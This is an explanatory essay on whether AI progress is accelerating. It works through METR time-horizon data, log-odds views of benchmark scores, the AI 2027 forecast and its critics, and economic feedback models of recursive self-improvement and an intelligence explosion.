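For now, the simplest explanation that fits both measures is that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, and that the slow year before made the change look larger. METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence for further acceleration, but it covers one company and relies partly on models that outsiders can't test.

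### Which tasks got easier faster?

Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted the data best. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. Epoch warns that a break would be hard to detect because the data include only about a year before reasoning models. But the lack of a speed-up could be real, because companies have not focused their recent training on working under such tight limits.

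The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Developers use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to improve models on this kind of work. Progress may have been slower where success is harder to check.

METR released a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026 that tests this more directly. The accompanying post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title adds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found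 none of the results useful.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar argument from data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. He finds that the length of real tasks completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart suggests. A few months of data from one company cannot show whether progress on such work sped up in 2024, but they are a reason not to assume it did.

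### Straight in Elo, exponential in odds

Even for a single task, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the unit of measurement. Ord gives the example of chess, where computers' progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in odds. In the Elo rating system for chess players, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and every additional 120 points or so doubles the odds.

The table shows an imaginary program that starts 800 points below a human champion and gains 100 points a year. It ignores draws.

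| Year | Rating compared with champion | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 4 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 16 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

The program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its chance of winning follows a logistic curve, but all three describe the same program improving at the same pace. A chart of the odds would seem to have a knee near its right-hand edge. A chart of the chance of winning would rise steeply around year 8, when the program overtakes the champion.

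As with Elo ratings, a fixed gain in the Epoch index multiplies a model's predicted odds on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. Steady growth of 14 points a year is therefore exponential growth in those odds. A kink would appear on both scales, but a gentle bend might appear on only one, which is another reason smooth acceleration is harder to establish.

### Why percentage scores follow an S-shape

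Percentages can make progress look far more sudden than it is. ARC-AGI-3 is a test set in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the setup the Foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons, according to its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The line would look almost vertical on a percentage chart covering several years.

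Converting scores to log-odds removes the limits at 0% and 100%. A score's log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to 100% minus the score. A score of 0.5% gives ln(0.5 / 99.5), or −5.3, and 62.7% gives ln(62.7 / 37.3), or +0.5.

| Period | Gain in percentage points | Points per month | Gain in log-odds | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to 24 July | 29.7 | about 7 | 4.5 | about 1.1 |
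| 24 July to 3 September | 32.5 | about 24 | 1.4 | about 1.0 |

Progress became more than three times as fast after July when measured in percentage points, but its speed stayed about the same in log-odds. The overall gain of 5.8 in log-odds in under six months is still very fast, since the odds rose more than 300-fold, but these scores show no sudden take-off in the summer. There are also too few results to establish that growth in log-odds was steady, as there are only three and one is so close to zero that a tenth of a percentage point matters.

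Any percentage score tends to follow an S-shaped curve if ability keeps improving. Designers usually make a new benchmark hard enough that the best models score near zero, and at first models improve without solving many more problems. The score then rises quickly as models become able to solve most of the problems. After that, only the hardest problems are left, so the same improvement in ability adds little to the score.

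The apparent steepness of the middle section depends on which problems the designers chose. If most are about equally hard, a small gain in ability can take a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. If their difficulty varies widely, the score rises gradually as ability improves.

This also makes percentages a poor basis for forecasts. If the ARC-AGI-3 score had kept rising at its July-to-September rate in percentage points, it would have passed 100% around 20 October, which is impossible. Extending the same period's trend in log-odds gives a score of about 89% on that date.

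## Forecasts in which each doubling comes faster than the last

It is unclear from the data whether AI progress sped up once or is still speeding up, but anyone who extrapolates it has to choose a shape for the curve. The best-known forecast that allows for continuing acceleration underlies *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In many of the forecast's simulations, each doubling of METR's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date.

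### The AI 2027 model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when a company would develop a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI must also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

Their simpler method starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes. They put the doubling time in March 2025 at 4.5 months, a compromise between the 7 months METR had found for 2019–2025 and faster recent trends. They then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of working time and Lifland's was ten years, at 2,000 working hours a year. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work but set a higher bar for METR's tests.

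Lifland gave a 45% chance that doubling times would stay the same (the "exponential" case), 45% that each would be 10% shorter than the last, and 10% that each would be 10% longer. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The model also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, so even the "exponential" case accelerated somewhat.

Both forecasters got a median date of 2027 from this method. A more complicated method, which added time for skills that the tests did not cover, gave Lifland a median of December 2028. When they allowed for factors outside the models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave 2033.

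### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, where r is between 0 and 1. The first n doublings take T + Tr + Tr² + … + Tr^(n−1) months, which adds up to T(1 − r^n) / (1 − r). As n grows, r^n shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into T / (1 − r) months.

The table uses a first doubling of 4 months.

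| Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling ends | Twentieth ends | All doublings end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | month 26 | month 35 | month 40 |
| 8% less | month 28 | month 41 | month 50 |
| 5% less | month 32 | month 51 | month 80 |
| The same time | month 40 | month 80 | never |
| 10% more | month 64 | month 229 | never |

The first few doublings barely differ between the rows. With 10% shrinkage, the second doubling takes 3.6 months instead of 4, a difference too small to detect in METR's data. But halving the shrinkage to 5% moves the asymptote from month 40 to month 80, and with no shrinkage there is no asymptote.

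This growth is hyperbolic, but gentler than in von Foerster's population equation. If the asymptote is s months from the start, the horizon after t months is its starting value divided by (1 − t/s)^k, where k = ln 2 / ln(1/r). With 10% shrinkage (r = 0.9), k is about 6.6, compared with 1 for an ordinary hyperbola.

In the forecast itself, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the asymptote comes 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten years takes about 16.3 doublings. With 10% shrinkage these take 37 months, and with a constant doubling time they take 73. Jurkovic's target is only about ten doublings away, which take 29 months with shrinkage and 45 without. (These figures leave out the help from AI with research and small adjustments for cost and unreleased models.)

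The shrinkage in doubling times also makes the target horizon much less important. Lifland's range for the target went up to 1,200 years. Raising it from ten years to 1,200 would delay the exponential forecast by 31 months, but would delay the forecast with shrinking doubling times by only about four. So a forecaster can be very unsure what horizon a superhuman coder requires and still get a narrow range of dates, but only by being confident about the shrinkage.

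In the model, each doubling requires less growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in software) than the last. A given amount of growth takes a fixed number of months only if effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate, so a fall in investment would delay the asymptote.

### Why longer tasks might add little difficulty

The main argument that each doubling will take less time than the last is that very long tasks mostly need the same skills as long ones. Lifland explains it in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which he and his colleagues published in December 2025. A task that takes a person one minute mostly tests specialised knowledge. One that takes months also requires planning, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Someone who can manage a 1,000-year project would need to learn little more to manage a 2,000-year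 one, whereas going from one minute to two could require a lot of new knowledge.

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* uses human programmers as a comparison. A good programmer can write both short and long programs, and a poor one can write neither, so program length hardly seems to matter.

The argument is plausible for projects lasting years, but the model applies the shrinkage from 15 minutes onwards. Lifland expects the shrinkage to become substantial only for tasks of weeks or months. He estimated how hard each doubling would be before checking what his estimates implied for the formula, and found the formula too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept it because he could not find a better one that was as simple. Fithian's finding that METR's tasks get harder more quickly beyond half an hour also gives little support to steady shrinkage at these lengths.

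Lifland also argues that an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must reach infinity at some finite point, which an exponential never does. However, growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before that point, which Lifland considers less likely but conceivable. So even if he is right that the horizon eventually becomes infinite, doubling times need not have started shrinking by 2025.

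The 2025 forecast also cited METR's finding that doublings had recently become faster. The December reply agreed that this was not strong evidence and relied more on the arguments about skills and infinite horizons.

### Titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. They argued that it gave too much weight to a curve with little theory or data behind it. They also showed that other curves fit METR's past results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

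Titotal objected that the asymptote date does not depend on the starting horizon, because the formula T / (1 − r) contains only the first doubling time and the shrinkage. If AI in March 2025 could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones, it would be about 36 doublings further from Lifland's ten-year target, which would add 13 years to the exponential forecast. With 10% shrinkage, the time to reach the target would increase only from 37 months to 45.

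The forecasters answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. In their view, how easy it is to double the horizon depends on what AI can already do, not on the date. A less capable AI would be at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer, so the whole curve should shift to later dates.

This reply is reasonable, but it means the curve must also fit the past. On METR's 50% measure, the horizon rose from about 0.04 minutes for GPT-2 in early 2019 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 72 months later. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months and each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, that rise should have taken about 92 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it should have taken 47. Both curves miss by roughly two years, in opposite directions, and a shrinkage of about 6.5% per doubling would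 fit. The GPT-2 figure is too uncertain for this to count as a measurement, and the reply gives such early models less weight.

Titotal had made a fuller check of this kind and found that the super-exponential version fitted the past badly. The forecasters traced much of the problem to a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the program used an AI research speedup of 3.06 times, when Lifland had intended 1.87 times. Running the model backwards with the same error implied that AI had once slowed research. Fixing the bug improved the super-exponential version's fit to past horizons and worsened the exponential version's. The forecasters admitted that the improvement was partly luck, since they had not tested the model on the past before publishing it.

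Titotal also objected to the end of the curve. With the original settings, the horizon would go from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Titotal asked what could cause this, since a company could not add much computing power or train an entirely new model in that time. This is a strong objection to taking the asymptote literally. It matters less for the forecast, which depends on the curve only up to Lifland's ten-year target. But doublings at that point would already take less than four weeks, so the objection still partly applies.

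Some outside readers shared these doubts. *The practical value of flawed models* calls the critique "phenomenal", and its author had already set the probability of super-exponential growth to about zero when trying the simulation. The post still defends using imperfect models. So do the forecasters, who argue in their reply that the alternative is to rely on intuition alone.

### What the forecasters changed

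Lifland had started revising the model in May 2025, before titotal's critique, after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. He made super-exponential growth less likely at the current horizon and more likely at longer ones, which fits the argument about skills better. He also stopped treating the 10% as certain and better accounted for research becoming harder as it advances. Together with the later bug fix, these changes moved his median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

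In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The earlier model's super-exponential case predicted one in January 2027.

| Reason for the later date | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI with research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
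| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | 1 year |

Despite all this, Lifland now thinks the super-exponential curve deserved a higher probability than the 45% he first gave it. But his median estimate of how much shorter each doubling is than the last fell from 10% to 8%, which moves the limit from 10 to 12.5 times the length of the first doubling.

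Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, tested how much the choice of curve affects the new model's forecast. With his other settings unchanged, a pure exponential delays full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If he also uses the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast becomes 2030. So the choice of which past years to extrapolate from can matter almost as much as the choice of curve.

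Kokotajlo prefers the super-exponential forecast on theoretical grounds, but he leans against treating the recent speed-up as evidence for it. Progress on other tests sped up too, including tests on which he does not expect super-exponential growth. He thinks companies probably got a boost by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which they cannot keep expanding at that pace once it takes up most of their training budget.

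### How the forecasts have fared

The central forecast was for 2027 or later, so the best early test is how the time horizon grows. In December 2025, AI Futures Project reported that the 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the old model's median settings implied, which accounted for 0.6 years of the five-year delay. Lifland also judged that his overall median of 2030 looked better than his more complicated model's result of December 2028. According to thezvi's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Kokotajlo had already moved his median to 2028 because of events since publication.

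The 50% horizon grew faster. The table starts that horizon at one hour in February 2025 and applies the forecast's doubling time to it, assuming no extra help from AI with research.

| Date | Constant 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4 hours | 4.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| April 2026 | 9 hours | 12 hours | about 17 hours |
| February 2027 | 40 hours | 150 hours | – |
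| February 2028 | 256 hours | about 20 working years | – |

The horizon was above both curves by April 2026, but this doesn't show that the doubling time is shrinking. A constant doubling time of about 3.4 months would also take the horizon from one hour to 17 hours. The 50% and 80% measures can diverge if new models manage longer tasks but still fail some short ones.

The two curves differ by a factor of less than 1.5 in April 2026, which is within METR's margin of error for a single model. They become easy to tell apart only after about two years, when horizons exceed 40 hours, well past the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. Kokotajlo had worried that METR would be unable to keep up, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. If METR stops measuring the horizon, forecasters may be unable to tell whether its growth is still exponential or heading for infinity.

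### What an infinite time horizon would mean

Ord argues that an infinite time horizon could mean only that an AI had become perfectly reliable at the kind of task in the test, not that it had unlimited intelligence. He compares the time horizon to what engineers call the mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. That time becomes infinite when the failure rate reaches zero.

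Suppose that in every hour of work, an AI has the same chance of making a mistake that ruins its task, and developers reduce that chance by one percentage point a year. If its chance of getting through an hour without such a mistake is p, its chance of completing a t-hour task is p^t. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is therefore ln 0.8 / ln p hours.

| Year | Chance of a fatal mistake each hour | 80% time horizon |
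|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4.4 hours |
| 1 | 4% | 5.5 hours |
| 2 | 3% | 7.3 hours |
| 3 | 2% | 11 hours |
| 4 | 1% | 22 hours |
| 5 | 0% | infinite |

The error rate falls in a straight line, while the horizon rises almost exactly along a hyperbola and reaches infinity in year 5. At that point, the AI's hourly success rate goes from just under 100% to 100%. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that comes from how something is measured. Physicists first found one at the edge of a black hole, and took decades to establish that it disappears in different coordinates.

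Real systems might never reach an error rate of zero, in which case the horizon would stay finite. A system that did could still lack abilities that the tasks do not test, such as creativity or learning efficiently from a few examples. Another AI could still be better than it at the same kind of work, by solving harder problems or using much less computing power.

Lifland partly agrees. He measures a task by how long people take to do it, so an AI has an infinite horizon if it can match people, at a reasonable speed and cost, on every task they can complete. He gives the example of ordinary programmers sped up 100 times, who could attempt a task 100 times in the time allowed for one attempt. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. That meets the required 80% success rate as long as the programmers can recognise a correct answer. They might therefore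 have an infinite horizon without any insight that ordinary programmers lack.

Lifland and Ord still disagree, mostly about which tasks an infinite horizon would cover. Lifland means an AI that can do every coding task people can, including projects that would take them centuries, which would be an enormous achievement. Ord means only the narrower range of tasks that METR tests. But Lifland does not expect every measure of ability to become infinite when the horizon does. His best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index will keep rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, because its scale does not depend on how long tasks take people.

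## The feedback condition for an intelligence explosion

*AI 2027* assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. An older line of research tries to derive such a number from a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In this research, a threshold in the growth equation determines whether each improvement shortens or lengthens the time until the next one.

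### Good, Solomonoff and Moravec

The British mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". His conclusion also assumes that each new machine is not much harder to design than the last. Otherwise, improvements could come more and more slowly even if machines did all the work.

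Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning theory, modelled the feedback loop mathematically in 1985. In Ord's summary of the model, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and then computers take over the research. Each doubling makes the digital researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, which adds up to 4 years.

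*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models the handover of research from people to computers. It uses W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers, and assumes that V = e^W, so each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If people add to W at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research and add to W at a rate proportional to their speed, V follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity in a finite time. If both contribute, the equation is dW/dt = 1 + V, where the 1 is the people's contribution. Its solution is V = 1 / (e^(−t) − 1), which reaches infinity at t = 0.

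In this mixed case, the computers' share of the research is V / (1 + V), which simplifies to e^t. The share therefore doubles every original doubling time until it reaches 100% at the asymptote.

| Computers' share of research | Growth rate compared with people alone | Original doubling times left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | 6.6 |
| 10% | 1.11 times | 3.3 |
| 25% | 1.33 times | 2 |
| 50% | 2 times | 1 |
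| 90% | 10 times | 0.15 |

The growth rate alone would give little warning, because it has risen by only 11% halfway through the last 6.6 doubling times. The share of research done by computers would be a much better early sign, if anyone could measure it.

Moravec thought that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and found the asymptote hard to remove. It disappeared when speed was proportional to knowledge, but returned when speed grew as the square of knowledge.

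Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, examined exponents above 1 by solving dx/dt = x^((n + 1)/n), starting from x = 1. The solution, (n / (n − t))^n, goes to infinity at t = n. An exponent of 2 gives an asymptote at time 1, an exponent of 1.2 at time 5, and an exponent of 1.01 at time 100. The asymptote comes later as the exponent approaches 1 and disappears only when the exponent equals 1.

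### The feedback exponent

Many later models use the same equation in the form

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the AI's capability, k is a constant and r is the feedback exponent. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). Each doubling of A multiplies this rate by 2^(r−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

If r is 1.2, that factor is 0.87, and the doubling times add up to 1 / (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 times the first one. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the total grows without limit. The table measures time in units of the first doubling.

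| Feedback exponent | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 20.2 | never |
| 1 | the same time | 10 | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1.4 | 0.76 times | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 2.0 | 2 |

The 10% shrinkage in *AI 2027* corresponds to an exponent of 1.15, although that model applied the shrinkage to the time horizon rather than to a general measure of capability. The exponent is 2 in Solomonoff's model and almost exactly 2 in von Foerster's population equation. Roodman's estimate for world output is equivalent to an exponent of 1.55.

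Progress continues even with an exponent below 1. With r = 0.8, capability grows a thousandfold in about twice the time it would take if the doubling time stayed constant.

The value of r depends on how someone measures capability. Squaring the measure, for example, changes an r of 1.2 to 1.1 and an r of 0.8 to 0.9. But no such change moves r across 1.

### More researchers against harder ideas

The feedback exponent combines several effects that economists study separately. The American economist Charles Jones proposed the standard equation for them in 1995:

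dA/dt = δL^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures how productive they are. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers. It is usually at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

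With a fixed number of researchers, the power of A is 1 − β, which is below 1 because β is positive, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. In Jones's model, technology can keep growing exponentially only because the number of researchers does too.

AI changes this because better software makes it possible to run more researchers. If a company has a fixed amount of computing power C, and A measures how efficiently its AI systems use it, the company has C × A units of AI labour. Substituting this for L gives

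dA/dt = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

so the feedback exponent is 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 when λ is greater than β, which means that the gain from more researchers exceeds the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6. When software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, which speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. But ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. Progress therefore becomes 1.15 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the previous one. If β were 1, progress would be slower after the workforce doubled than before.

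This resembles Kremer's model of population and ideas, except that AI labour would grow as soon as a company installed better software.

Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of labour, since it treats all AI researchers as equally able. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But nobody has a good equation for that, partly because there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

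### Estimates of the return on research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this loop could overcome the growing difficulty of research and make AI progress accelerate significantly. They also use the letter r, but for the ratio λ/β. This ratio differs from the feedback exponent, but both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, the ratio is 1.33 and the feedback exponent is 1.2.

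The ratio is useful because researchers can estimate it from history. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of technology is constant only if λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. During a period of steady progress, λ/β is therefore the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, the ratio is 1.5. Eth and Davidson base their case on evidence that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

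Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with very wide 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes the possibility that progress would fade.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) averaged the central estimates for the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling take 76% as long as the one before. If AI did all the research and the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The paper's 22 authors include Eth and Davidson, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

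With the same figures, the equation reaches its asymptote at about 19 months, two months after progress becomes ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues don't expect the equation to hold that far. They note that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year, and that real research has steps that must happen in order.

The value of 1.40 for λ is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, although duplicated work should keep the gain below 2. This could be because computing power grew at the same time as the workforce, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger computers. Chan and colleagues discuss this bias in the estimates. If λ were 1 and the ratio λ/β stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. If the estimated ratio is too high, there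 may be no acceleration.

The other data are weak too. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out anyone whose useful work appeared elsewhere. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after the main training run, and including these could raise the ratio.

### The limit set by computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and adding researchers does not provide more of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If extra researchers mostly wait for computing power, λ is much smaller than it would be with an unlimited supply, and the feedback exponent could fall below 1.

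Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. A company could therefore run more experiments on the same computers and finish its training runs sooner, which would let progress keep accelerating.

Whether this reply works depends on how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a company can run 100 useful experiments a month. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run 200 experiments of the old size. But the company also uses that software to train its best models, so their training gets twice as much out of the same computers. If experiments have to grow in step with those models to be informative, the company can still run only 100 a month.

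Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research was inconclusive. Nordhaus asked the reverse question about the whole economy, namely how easily computing can replace labour.

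A related problem is that some algorithms help only at large scale. The gains from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are small when developers train with little computing power and grow as they use more. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is T × A or T × T, whichever is smaller, where T is the computing power used for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is fixed at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100 and add nothing after that. In this model, even a brilliant automated research team would eventually stop making useful discoveries until someone built more computers.

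Working in parallel also has limits. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this concern. A million researchers can't finish a series of experiments a million times as fast as one researcher if each experiment depends on the results of the one before it.

AI might ease the limit on computing power by helping to design and produce chips, or by earning the money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one model. Progress in one field of research raises productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning super-exponential, if these feedback loops together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

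The loops can do this together even if none could alone. In a version of the model that Cunningham and colleagues set out, the loops' strengths must add up to more than 1. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the economic loops added 0.4, the total of 1.1 would be enough.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. This result depends on software research being fully automated. They find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent a singularity if automation spreads fast enough, but nobody has good data on how fast it will spread.

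The loops would also run at different speeds. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill discuss separate loops for software, chip technology and chip production in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). Companies can put better software to use in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues note.

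### Acceleration without an asymptote

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, feedback is instantaneous, so every tiny improvement immediately helps with the next. Ord thinks this makes an asymptote look much easier to reach than it is. Real improvements come in cycles, in which an AI system develops something better and researchers then put it to use. He calls the length of one cycle the generation time.

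Suppose A starts at 1 and increases by A² in each yearly cycle. A would be 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and more than 3 million after five. If A instead grew continuously, following the equation dA/dt = A², it would reach infinity after one year. With yearly cycles, A is finite at every date, for the same reason that Bellina and colleagues gave for populations that grow in generations.

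An asymptote requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. In Solomonoff's model it halves every cycle, which is easily fast enough. If successive cycles instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote, even though after ten years the AI systems would have completed about 12,000 cycles and would be finishing another roughly every 43 minutes.

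The size of each improvement matters much less than how fast the generation time shrinks. If it shrinks fast enough, even a fixed gain per cycle takes A to infinity, but otherwise no finite gain per cycle is large enough.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A cycle that only rewrites the software giving a model its tools and instructions can take seconds, but he expects the gains from such changes to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Training a new model can take three months or more, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades.

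If each cycle improves AI by a fixed percentage and cycles can only get so short, Ord expects growth to go through several phases. It is exponential while people do the research, then accelerates as AI shortens the cycles. Once the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off at some limit.

Forecasters who fitted a hyperbola to data from the accelerating phase could get an excellent fit and still predict an asymptote that never arrives, as happened with the population equation.

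The simple equation also cannot produce growth that is faster than exponential but finite at every date, because any exponent above 1 leads to an asymptote. Kurzweil preferred an equation that can, with growth proportional to W log W. With cycles of fixed length, such growth occurs whenever the gain per cycle more than doubles each time capability doubles.

Therefore, no finite set of measurements can show whether growth is heading for an asymptote unless the forecaster already knows the form of the equation. Ord gives the example of an AI that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. A measured feedback exponent above 1 is still evidence of acceleration, but the exponent could fall at a level of capability nobody has reached yet.

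Near the threshold, noise makes it even harder to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. With an exponent of 1.1, each doubling of capability raises the growth rate by only 7%. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds randomness to the feedback equation because the usual version cannot show how uncertain the asymptote date is, or how early an observer could detect the acceleration.

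AI progress could become dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate. If automation made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. A doubling time of 4.5 months would fall to about two weeks. On a logarithmic axis, progress would appear as two straight lines joined at a kink, with no asymptote. Ord warns that this could still create many of the dangers of an explosion, since companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond.

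AI systems doing research could produce such a jump through their numbers alone. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming the systems cost about as much to run as today's. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. If the workforce became a thousand times as large and had enough computing power for its experiments, research would at first speed up tenfold even if λ were only a third. Whether the pace then rose or fell would depend on the feedback exponent.

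### Has the loop started?

Several company leaders have said that this feedback has begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* by claiming that "the takeoff has started". He called the help that researchers already got from AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described progress as one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That description fits an exponential curve, but such a curve has no point at which a takeoff could start. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry.

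These statements are true if they mean only that AI helps build better AI. By that standard, the loop in computing started decades ago, when engineers first used computers to design chips. Cunningham and colleagues set a stricter test called self-sustaining acceleration, which requires progress to keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stop growing. They use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

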